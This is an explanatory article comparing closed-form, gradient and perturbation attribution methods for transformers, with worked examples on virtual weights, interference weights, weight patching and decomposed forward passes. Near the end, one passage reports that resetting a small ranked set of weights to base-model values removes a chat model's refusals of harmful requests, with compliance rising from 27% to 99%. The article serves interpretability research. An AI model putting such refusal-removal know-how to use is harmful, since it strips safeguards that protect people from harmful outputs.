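# Closed-form structural attribution compared with gradient and perturbation attribution in faithfulness tests

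## What is an attribution, and when is it faithful?

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of a neural network, or of the network's input, contributed to a chosen output. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, a person who wants to know why it labelled a scan as cancerous, or why a language model continued a sentence with a particular word, has no rule to look up. Attribution methods instead assign a score to each pixel, word or internal part.

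Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ordering. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each makes its own assumptions about what "contribution" means. A reader needs to know those assumptions to tell what the scores should predict.

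### What can receive a score

The simplest attributions score a model's inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of each input's contribution to the prediction, measured relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image for a vision network or a vector of zeros for a text model. A baseline is hard to avoid, because when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause.

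An attribution can also score training examples or internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat input, training-data and component attribution as one problem with different targets. Training-data attribution concerns how the model was formed, whereas the other two concern the finished model. A component can be anything from a whole layer to a single connection. *FlyHack* (2026), for example, scores each of 604 connections in a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system.

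Much of the work on components concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers exchange information only through it.

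Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between token positions. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. It then takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions and adds it to the stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are called neurons.

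After the last layer comes normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size, and then an "unembedding" matrix that produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit: the higher it is, the more probable the model makes that token as the next one. With *e* for the embedding, *a* and *m* for the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and *L* for the number of layers of each kind, the logits at one position are

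(*e* + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + … + *a*_L + *m*_L) · *G* · *W*_U / σ

where *G* is a learned scaling, *W*_U is the unembedding matrix and σ is the root mean square of the entries of the sum in brackets. (Some models use a slightly different normalisation.) The formula looks linear, and nearly is. The exceptions are the attention patterns, the nonlinear function inside each MLP, and the normalisation, which most models also apply at the entrance to every layer.

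### Three ways to compute the scores

Closed-form structural attribution uses algebra on the model's weights or dynamics, sometimes with values recorded during one run, and never disturbs the model. For example, one can hold σ in the formula above at its value for the given input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits are then linear in the layer outputs, so each logit splits exactly into one term per layer plus a term for the embedding. A factor held fixed like this is called a frozen nonlinearity.

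"Closed-form structural attribution" is an umbrella label for methods that go by several names in the literature. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into layer terms. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix "virtual weights". This product gives the strength of the link between the two layers through the residual stream. *DePass* (2025), one of a group of methods known as decomposed forward passes, freezes the attention scores and MLP activations so that the whole calculation breaks into additive pieces with no remainder. For recurrent and state-space models, which process a sequence step by step, the equivalent is to unroll the recurrence. Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods by technique into perturbation, gradient and linear approximation, and their table of representative methods has no row for algebraic decomposition.

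Gradient attribution starts from the derivative of the output with respect to each part, which measures how fast the output changes when that part changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by that part's value. Integrated gradients averages each derivative along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the change in that part's value between the two.

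Perturbation attribution is the most literal of the three methods. The experimenter removes or replaces a part, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Removing a part is called ablation. Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. Each part requires a separate run, so the amount of compute grows with the number of parts.

### A linear example

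The function *f* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1 outputs 5 at the input (2, 1) and 1 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times input | 3 × 2 = 6 | −2 × 1 = −2 |
| Gradient times input | slope 3, times 2 = 6 | slope −2, times 1 = −2 |
| Integrated gradients | average slope 3, times (2 − 0) = 6 | average slope −2, times (1 − 0) = −2 |
| Single-input ablation | *f*(2, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 5 − (−1) = 6 | *f*(2, 1) − *f*(2, 0) = 5 − 7 = −2 |

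All four methods give 6 and −2. The scores add up to 4, which is the difference between the output and the baseline output. This property is completeness, also called conservation. The constant 1 receives no score because it is also in the baseline output.

This agreement holds for every linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, studied gradient times input, integrated gradients, single-input ablation and two other backpropagation rules. They defined a property called Sensitivity-*n*, which holds when the scores of every group of *n* inputs sum to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They proved that the methods have this property for every *n* if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and that in this case all of them give the same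 scores. The methods can't have the property for every *n* on other models because one score per input can't record the effects of inputs in combination.

The result assumes that all the methods use the same baseline. With (1, 1) as the baseline, integrated gradients and ablation give 3 and 0, because *x*₂ equals its baseline value. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline and still gives 6 and −2. A different baseline can therefore change the attribution to *x*₂ from negative to zero, even though the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines as zero, the average over the data, samples from the training set, and one suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

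It also assumes that everyone wants to know the same thing. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final sum and the second $10,000. But the second has the larger slope, so an extra dollar there would add $10, compared with $1.05 in the first. Ranking the investments by contribution and by slope therefore gives opposite orders, and both are correct.

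Every other disagreement between the methods must come from nonlinearity. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this for activation patching inside transformers. An experimenter can insert the altered activation into a run on the original input, or the original activation into a run on the altered input, and the two procedures often score the same component differently. The difference is an interaction between the component and the signals that bypass it through the residual stream. The paper proves that this difference is zero when the later layers act as an affine map (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range, and is otherwise at most proportional to the curvature of those layers.

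### Direct and total effects

In a network with several layers, "the effect of a component" has two meanings. The total effect is the change in output from altering the component and letting everything after it recompute. The direct effect is the change in output from altering the component while holding all other components at their original values, so that the difference reaches the output only by the direct path through the residual stream.

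A component's direct and total effects can differ even when everything is linear. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit, and a later component B takes A's output and adds −0.8 times A's contribution, or −4, so the logit is 1. If we set A to zero and hold B at −4, the logit drops to −4, so A's direct effect is 5. If we let B recompute, it also goes to zero and the logit drops only to 0, so A's total effect is 1. Direct logit attribution gives 5 and ordinary ablation gives 1 because they correspond to different interventions, so the difference is not a measurement error.

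Components at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the next-token logits, because they influence the final position only through attention.

McGrath and colleagues measured both quantities in a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts that call for a remembered fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it might also disrupt later computation. The two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers. These results come from one model and from whole layers, not single heads, but they show that the distinction matters in practice.

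### Agreement and validity

Many authors call an attribution faithful when it reflects the model's actual reasoning, which nobody can check directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes two testable conditions. Both are defined for a stated family of interventions, such as "replace any one input token with a mask", and the first also needs a tolerance, ξ.

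Agreement requires that the scores predict the effects of the interventions. For any intervention in the family, an analyst uses the scores alone to predict how much the logit will change, then runs the model with the intervention in place. The predicted and observed changes may differ by at most ξ. In the linear example, the scores of 6 and −2 predict that setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, setting *x*₂ to zero raises it by 2, and setting both to zero lowers it by 4. All three predictions are exact, so ξ can be zero.

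Validity requires that the model learned to handle the interventions, either because training included the altered states or because it explicitly prepared the model for them. Calculations on *f* alone cannot establish this. If *f* were a trained model and *x*₁ a person's height in metres, setting *x*₁ to zero would create a person unlike any in the training data, and the output would be an extrapolation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this problem for tests that delete pixels from an image. The prediction may collapse because the deleted pixels mattered, or because the network was not trained on images like that.

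The standard methods risk failing different conditions. Gradients may not satisfy agreement because they describe infinitesimal changes, while users mostly care about removal or replacement, and the model may not be close to linear over a step that large. Perturbation methods make changes of the right size, but their validity is doubtful because zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks usually fall outside the training distribution.

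The validity condition is stricter than common practice, and few ablation experiments on conventional language models would meet it. It suits Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, because the company trains a language model on partly masked text, so missing tokens are a normal part of that model's input. An unnatural intervention can still reveal what causes what inside a network, but the result may not describe how the network behaves on the inputs people give it.

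Agreement can be trivial, because a single-input ablation score is the observed effect of one ablation and so "predicts" that ablation perfectly. The informative tests use other interventions. When Ancona and colleagues compared summed scores with the effect of removing random groups of inputs from image and text classifiers, the correlation for single-input ablation fell steadily as the groups grew. The replacement value also matters. *FlyHack* treats replacement by zero, by an average and by a value from a contrasting input as separate causal questions, and adapts its gradient methods to each. A claim that scores are faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions.

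### Why completeness is not faithfulness

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output. This is only one equation, however many scores there are, so very different sets of scores can satisfy it. In the linear example, 6 and −2 do, but so do 2 and 2, or 100 and −96. The last pair implies that removing *x*₁ would lower the output by 100, when the true figure is 6. Completeness guarantees that the scores agree with only one intervention, returning every input to the baseline at once. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed little more for it. They called it a "sanity check" on the accounting, desirable where the size of the output matters, as with an insurance premium.

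With only one input, completeness fully determines the score, but the score can still be misleading. For example, two functions can both equal 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2, where the first rises steadily and the second climbs to 1.5 at *x* = 1 and falls from there on. Every complete method gives *x* a score of 1 in both cases, yet a small increase from *x* = 2 raises the output of the first function and lowers that of the second.

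*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity. It covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that a feature in a model without interactions gets the score it would have on its own. Integrated gradients is one such method, and so is SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. The theorem considers a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near a given input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. If the baseline reaches outside that neighbourhood and the class of models is moderately rich, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no decision rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

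The guarantee is worst-case over all models in the class, and the scores may do better on a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and they recommend simply querying the model many times about the change of interest. A more important limit is that their result concerns changes close to the input. It leaves open how well the same scores predict the effect of a return to the baseline.

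It is doubtful that completeness is necessary for faithfulness once faithfulness is relative to a set of interventions. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) treats formal principles in general as necessary but not sufficient for a good method, and lists single-input ablation among the methods that break them. But consider single-input ablation on *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the baseline. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1. The scores add up to 2, which violates completeness because the output is only 1 above its baseline value, yet each score is exactly the effect of removing that input alone.

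## What can be read from the weights alone?

A trained model's weights are the same for every input, so attributions computed from them without running the model would describe the model in general, not its behaviour on one prompt. The residual stream makes this partly possible because components write to it by addition and read from it by matrix multiplication.

### Virtual weights

Consider a residual stream with only two dimensions. An early neuron has the writing vector (1, 2), so when its activation is *s* it adds *s* × (1, 2) to the stream. A later neuron has the reading vector (3, −1), and its input is the dot product of this vector with the whole stream. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each component that wrote to it. The early neuron's term is

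(3, −1) · *s*(1, 2) = *s*(3 × 1 − 1 × 2) = *s* × 1

The virtual weight between the two neurons is therefore 1, and an activation of 4 in the first adds 4 to the input of the second. If the reading vector were (2, −1), the virtual weight would be 0 and the first neuron would have no direct effect on the second, however strongly it fired. Each entry in the matrix of virtual weights between two layers is one such dot product.

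A virtual weight covers only the direct path between two layers. The layers in between don't change it, since their outputs are separate terms in the residual stream's sum. They can still cancel the signal by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to free up space in the stream.

The individual coordinates have no such meaning, because rotating every writing and reading vector in the same way would change the entries 1, 2, 3 and −1 but not the dot product or the model's behaviour. In models with normalisation, a virtual weight is exact only up to a factor that depends on the input.

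### Two matrices for each attention head

An attention head does two separable things: it chooses which positions to draw on, and it moves information from them. Elhage and colleagues give each its own matrix. At position *j*, where the stream holds the vector *x*ⱼ, the head computes a value *W*_V *x*ⱼ. It averages the values using the attention pattern *A* and multiplies the result by an output matrix *W*_O. What it adds to the stream at position *i* is therefore

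Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (*W*_O *W*_V) *x*ⱼ

The output-value matrix, *W*_O *W*_V, determines what the head adds for each position it attends to. The attention pattern is computed from a score for each pair of positions, the dot product of a query *W*_Q *x*ᵢ and a key *W*_K *x*ⱼ. This score equals *x*ᵢᵀ(*W*_Qᵀ *W*_K)*x*ⱼ, where *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K is the query-key matrix.

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, multiplying the output-value matrix by the unembedding on one side and the embedding on the other gives a table of how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The query-key matrix gives a similar table of attention scores between tokens. The tables are exact, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries.

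Elhage and colleagues used the query-key and output-value tables to find mistakes that would be hard to explain without looking inside the model. For the phrase "keep … in mind", the query-key table holds the score between "in" and "keep", and the output-value table holds the effect of "keep" on the prediction of "mind", which does not depend on "in". A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in the weights.

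The query-key table has a limitation that the output-value table does not have. A token's score alone does not determine how much attention it receives, because that also depends on every other score in the context. Among ten positions, a token with a score of 5 receives 94% of the attention if the other nine scores are 0, but only 49% if one of those nine is 5 instead. Scores for different current tokens are also not comparable, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise them.

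The extended output-value table has billions of entries, too many to inspect individually, but its eigenvalues can summarize whether a head copies. A head that copies should raise the logit of the token it attends to, and a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with manual inspection. However, positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. The matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the −1 on its diagonal means that the second token lowers its own logit.

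Weights can also suggest which heads work together. To score a pair of heads in different layers, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices and divided the size of the product by the sizes of the factors. In a two-layer model, the only strong links ran from one first-layer head to the keys of certain second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads were "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. A software bug introduced an error into the published chart of these scores, which the team later corrected, so the separate checks matter. The induction heads worked as predicted on repeated sequences of random tokens. Paths in which one head passes on what another has moved had scored low, and an ablation confirmed that they contributed little to the model's accuracy.

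### Why a large weight can do nothing

A virtual weight has an effect only when its source is active and its target can respond. Suppose the early neuron in the first example fires only on Chinese text, where other inputs always hold the later neuron far below its firing threshold. The two never fire together, so removing the weight between them would change nothing on any real input. We can't learn this from the weights alone, because it depends on the data.

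Such weights are common. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that many virtual weights in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. They then studied such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine completely. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, which imitates the layer using units that are easier to interpret, called features. An error term makes up for what the transcoder gets wrong. They wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

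Turner and colleagues scored each weight by an estimate of how much its removal would change the model's output probabilities, which they call effectiveness. For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s* to the logit of a token with probability *p*, the score is

½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*)

The average runs over the training text. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the model gives the token a probability near 0 or 1. A very large weight can therefore score almost zero if its target is never a plausible continuation when its source is active.

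For the token "IN", the largest direct weight points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. It is also harmful, because it only raises the probability of a wrong answer. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, plausible capital-letter continuations such as "T" and "E" ranked highest.

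A virtual weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps the model. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and the opening bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights do help. Over the whole model, though, effectiveness was a much better criterion than size for choosing which weights to remove. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss, the model's average prediction error, by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same share of weights by size, smallest first, always raised the loss more.

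Even an effective ranking leaves many weights to read. Nearly half of a random sample of weights helped the model at least slightly, which would mean more than a hundred million helpful weights in a network of 2.9 million parameters. A weight can also mislead when read alone, because other signals may offset its effect. For example, one feature fires on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. An almost equal and opposite signal about position reaches the feature through attention, so the two add up to a roughly constant amount.

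### Interference weights

Superposition is the usual explanation for why training leaves large harmful weights in place. In superposition, a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. In this example, the features' writing vectors have length 1 and are at 120° to one another, and a later layer reads each feature with that feature's writing vector. The layer's task is to reproduce the three activations, so the virtual weight from each feature should be 1 to itself and 0 to the other two. The weight to itself is 1, but the weight to each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. No choice of vectors can produce all the ideal weights, because a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2 and the matrix of ideal weights has rank 3.

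Suppose the layer ends with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the layer computes (1, −0.5, −0.5) and outputs (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If the first two are both active, it computes (0.5, 0.5, −1) and outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), when the right answer is (1, 1, 0). The unwanted weights cause errors only when features are active together. If that is rare, the model gains more from representing the third feature than it loses to the errors.

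*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such entries interference weights and considers two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one, here −0.5. The second counts a weight as interference if deleting it alone leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The two definitions can give different results, and both take a lot of computation to apply to a large model. Turner and colleagues use the second.

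Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their informal note like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Its first toy model represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. Two training runs from different random starts produced consistent useful weights but unrelated interference weights. In real models the two kinds of weight also overlap in size, so the researchers built a harder case. A fixed rule multiplies 128 input features by a matrix *A*, subtracts 0.1 and applies a ReLU to produce 128 outputs. Only about 200 of the 16,384 entries of *A* are non-zero. A network must learn this rule through a 16-dimensional bottleneck, and the product of its two weight matrices, *U*, contains the virtual weights. Because the experimenter knows *A*, this model can be used to test attribution methods.

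### Testing virtual weights on the toy model

Olah and colleagues asked how well scores that take little compute could pick out the useful weights, which they defined as those that raise the loss by more than 0.0001 when removed individually. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model and added three methods that take more compute. Their only change to the model was to keep the matrix that compresses the inputs frozen during training, which they found reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. The methods ranked the weight from input *j* to output *i* as follows.

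| Score | How it ranks the weight *U*ᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| Virtual weight | *U*ᵢⱼ itself |
| Expected attribution | *U*ᵢⱼ times the average of input *j*, counted as zero whenever output *i* is off |
| Target-weighted attribution | *U*ᵢⱼ times the average of input *j*, weighted by the size of output *i* |
| Co-activation frequency | How often input *j* and output *i* are active together |
| Expected gradients | Integrated gradients, estimated at random points on the path |
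| Matryoshka attribution (two versions, with different optimisers) | A ranking learned by gradient descent, so that keeping only the top-ranked weights preserves the output |

Only the first score uses the weights alone. The next three use statistics about activity to correct or replace it. The gradient and learned methods also use the loss.

Arora and colleagues compared the rankings in three ways and report the results as curves. The first comparison was with the non-zero entries of *A*. A method the paper calls "stepless" integrated gradients recovered these best, and expected gradients and Matryoshka attribution also recovered them far better than the four low-compute scores did. The second comparison was with the single-weight intervention, which measures the change in loss when one weight is set to zero. Expected gradients and both versions of Matryoshka attribution came close to the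 intervention's own ranking, while the raw virtual weight and the other low-compute scores were again far behind.

The third comparison removed many weights at once. Arora and colleagues kept the top-ranked weights unchanged, set the others to zero and measured the loss for sets of different sizes. One version of Matryoshka attribution, trained with the Adam optimiser, gave the cleanest curve of loss against set size. It also ranked the interference weights by helpfulness, and at some sizes the reduced network had a lower loss than what the paper calls the true model, presumably the trained network with every weight in place. The other methods ranked the interference weights poorly, including those that had almost matched the single-weight effects.

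A ranking can be correct for each weight individually but wrong for a group of weights. If two interference weights always contribute +0.5 and −0.5 together to the same output, and the correct output is 0, the contributions cancel and the squared error is 0. Deleting either weight alone raises the error to 0.25, so both look useful, but deleting both leaves it at 0. Olah and colleagues measured how much of the loss a ranking accounts for by adding up single-weight effects, which would give 0.5 here even though the pair's joint effect is 0.

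The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Matryoshka attribution trains on almost exactly the quantity that the third comparison measures, while the scores that need little compute don't use the loss at all. Those scores are useful because testing every virtual weight in a large model is impractical. The result also comes from one small network. But in that network, the size of a virtual weight in *U* was clearly a poor guide to its effect, even with a perfectly known set of features and no layers in between. Olah and colleagues think interference may be the fundamental obstacle to describing a whole model's circuits from its weights. Avoiding it was a major reason why Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation on one prompt at a time in *Circuit Tracing*.

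### Intervening on real weights

Deleting a virtual weight is an artificial operation. The toy network's 16,384 virtual weights come from only 4,096 real ones, so no edit to the real weights can remove just one virtual weight without changing others. The experimenter has to run the expanded matrix of virtual weights instead. Claims about the parameters a model actually stores need a different test.

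In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for pairs of models with the same architecture, such as a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, keep the prompt the same and measure how much of the tuned model's behaviour the base model then shows. They copy all of a neuron's input and output weights, but only the query and output matrices of an attention head, because in many models several heads share the key and value matrices.

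The measurement uses an internal signal, since a single next token can't show whether a model is obeying an instruction such as "write in capital letters". Sun and colleagues first average the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction. This gives a direction that stands for the instruction. They take it from the layer where adding it to the base model best restores the behaviour. If *F* is the similarity between a model's residual stream and this direction, the score of component *c* is

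(*F* of the base model with *c* copied in − *F* of the base model) / (*F* of the tuned model − *F* of the base model)

averaged over prompts. A score of 0.2 means that the component's new weights alone recover a fifth of the gap.

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching between the same two models, which copies a component's activation instead of its weights. The two methods picked out largely different components. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Removing the heads did serious damage, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly gather and route a signal that the neurons' weights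 create. A component can therefore matter a lot on a given run even if training did not store the new ability in its weights.

Copying every neuron in turn is slow, so they also use a first-order screening score. It multiplies the change in each weight, Δθ, by the derivative of *F* with respect to that weight in the base model, adds up the products over the component, and divides by the same gap:

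Σ Δθ × (∂*F*/∂θ) / (*F* of the tuned model − *F* of the base model)

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the quick score cut the time to score all neurons from about 20 days to 28 seconds, but it is less accurate than exact scoring. Averaged over six tasks, about two-thirds of the top 20 heads by the quick score were also in the exact top 20 at all three model sizes. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 53% at 8 billion and 49% at 13 billion. Sun and colleagues therefore use the quick score to choose candidates for exact tests.

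The first-order estimate is inaccurate partly because weights within a component multiply one another. If *F* were the product of two weights, and tuning changed them from (1, 1) to (2, 3), copying both would raise *F* by 5, from 1 to 6. The first-order estimate is only 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, because it leaves out the product of the two changes.

Components also interact. When Sun and colleagues removed the early neurons in ranked order, performance collapsed abruptly after a fairly small number, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. As with the virtual weights, testing one part at a time would miss this. Arora and colleagues tested a large set at once to find the weights that make an 8-billion-parameter chat model refuse harmful requests. Resetting the 1% of weights that Matryoshka attribution ranked highest to their base-model values raised compliance on held-out harmful requests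 from 27% to 99%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Resetting the 1% ranked highest by expected gradients raised compliance almost as much, to 96%, but harmed instruction-following far more. Changing the weights that Matryoshka attribution selected is therefore enough to remove refusals, though changing other sets might also work.

Both experiments attribute the difference between two models. If the base model already has an ability in full, there is no gap to recover, so swapping weights can't locate that ability.

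## What can be computed exactly for one input to a transformer?

Virtual weights leave out everything that depends on the input: which positions each head attends to, how strongly each neuron fires and how much normalisation rescales the stream. After the model runs on a prompt, these are known numbers. Freezing them leaves only additions and matrix multiplications, so the output is exactly a sum of parts.

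Freezing works because each nonlinearity in a transformer multiplies something linear. With σ fixed, normalisation is rescaling by a constant, and with the attention weights fixed, a head computes a weighted sum. Many modern activation functions are gates. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input *x* by sigmoid(*x*), a number between 0 and 1. With that number fixed, SiLU is a constant times *x*.

Consider a head that reads and writes only one coordinate of the residual stream, and ignore the normalisation before the head. The coordinate is 4 at the first token and 2 at the second. From the second position, the head attends to the first with weight 0.75 and to its own position with weight 0.25, and it doubles each value it moves. It therefore adds 0.75 × 2 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 6 + 1 = 7, which brings the coordinate at the second position to 9. If the final σ is 3 and the target logit equals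 the rescaled coordinate, the logit is 9/3 = 3. The first token contributes 6/3 = 2 of this, and the second contributes (2 + 1)/3 = 1, from its original value and the amount the head adds from it.

The same arithmetic works for whole language models, as Golden (2025) showed in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* for the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, among others. Golden left the forward pass alone but treated the frozen factors as constants when computing derivatives. This gives one matrix *J*ᵢ for each input token, and the model's final vector should equal

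*J*₁*x*₁ + *J*₂*x*₂ + … + *J*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum matched the real output to about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit. Ordinary derivatives, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce it. The result depends on linear layers without additive constants, called biases, which many open models lack. A model with biases needs extra terms for them.

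The match holds only at the input for which Golden computed the matrices. A nearby input would have different attention weights and gates, and so different matrices. An exact sum, like completeness in general, guarantees nothing about how the model would respond to a changed token.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution treats only the final σ as a constant. The analyst runs the model and records σ and what each layer adds to the residual stream at the last position. The analyst then multiplies the target token's column of the unembedding matrix by the learned scaling *G* and 1/σ. Each layer's score is the dot product of its output with the resulting vector.

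The table gives a worked example with a two-dimensional stream, one layer of each kind and *G* equal to 1. The unembedding columns are (2, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 2) for "Rome". The outputs sum to (4, 4), so σ is 4.

| Added to the stream | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attention (2, 1) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| MLP (1, 3) | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
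| Total (4, 4) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The MLP layer adds as much to the logit of "Paris" as the attention layer does, but it adds even more to the logit of "Rome". Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the MLP layer makes "Paris" less likely relative to "Rome". The difference between the logits of two candidate answers is therefore often a better target for attribution than a single logit.

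An analyst can divide an attention layer's score among its heads and the positions they attend to, and an MLP layer's score among its neurons, without further approximation. A neuron's score is its activation times the dot product of its writing vector with the scaled unembedding column.

Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects, so its scores are least informative for early layers, which act mostly through later ones (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation*). The method also ignores a component's influence on σ.

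ALTI-Logit attributes only part of the logit to the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how it keeps each MLP layer's direct term whole but divides each attention layer's term among the input tokens, with attention weights and normalisation frozen. The logit then equals the sum of the token scores and the MLP terms. Whatever reached the logit through an MLP layer stays assigned to that layer.

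### The decomposed forward pass

DePass, the decomposed forward pass, carries the split through every layer, including the MLPs. At each position it stores the stream as a list of vectors, one for each part of the prompt or model that the analyst wants to score. To score tokens, it starts with each position's embedding assigned to its own token and zeros for all the others. It then updates every part at every layer:

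- Normalisation multiplies all parts at a position by the same recorded factor.
- Each head moves every part separately, so part *c* at position *i* gains Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ(*W*_O *W*_V)*x*ⱼ,c, where *x*ⱼ,c is part *c* of the normalised stream at position *j*.
- Each neuron adds its recorded activation times its writing vector, divided among the parts.

After the last layer, the dot product of each part with the scaled unembedding column is its share of the logit.

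The division of a neuron's output needs a rule, because DePass fixes the whole activation and not just a gate. With the activation held constant, nothing in the algebra determines how much of it each part caused. If *f* is the neuron's reading vector and *x*_c is part *c* of the stream, *DePass* uses the softmax function:

share of part *c* = exp(*f* · *x*_c) / Σ_d exp(*f* · *x*_d)

where *d* runs over all the parts. This rule is a convention, since any shares that add up to one leave the total unchanged. Suppose that two parts have dot products of 3 and −1 with a ReLU neuron's reading vector, so the neuron's activation is 2. The *DePass* team compared three rules, which would divide the activation as follows.

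| Rule | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Subtract the lowest dot product, then divide in proportion | 2 | 0 |
| Divide in proportion to the dot products | 3 | −1 |

Each row sums to 2. In the last row, the second part's score is negative because that part reduced the neuron's activation. Softmax shares are always positive, so under softmax that part still gets a small positive share of the activation.

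The choice still made a large difference in practice. On factual prompts, the team removed the top-scoring 10% of tokens from the input of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The probability of the correct answer changed by an average of 80.8% with softmax shares, 64.8% with the second rule and 59.4% with proportional shares. Softmax was also best when the team kept only the top-scoring tokens. The team justifies softmax by these results and acknowledges that it began as a heuristic.

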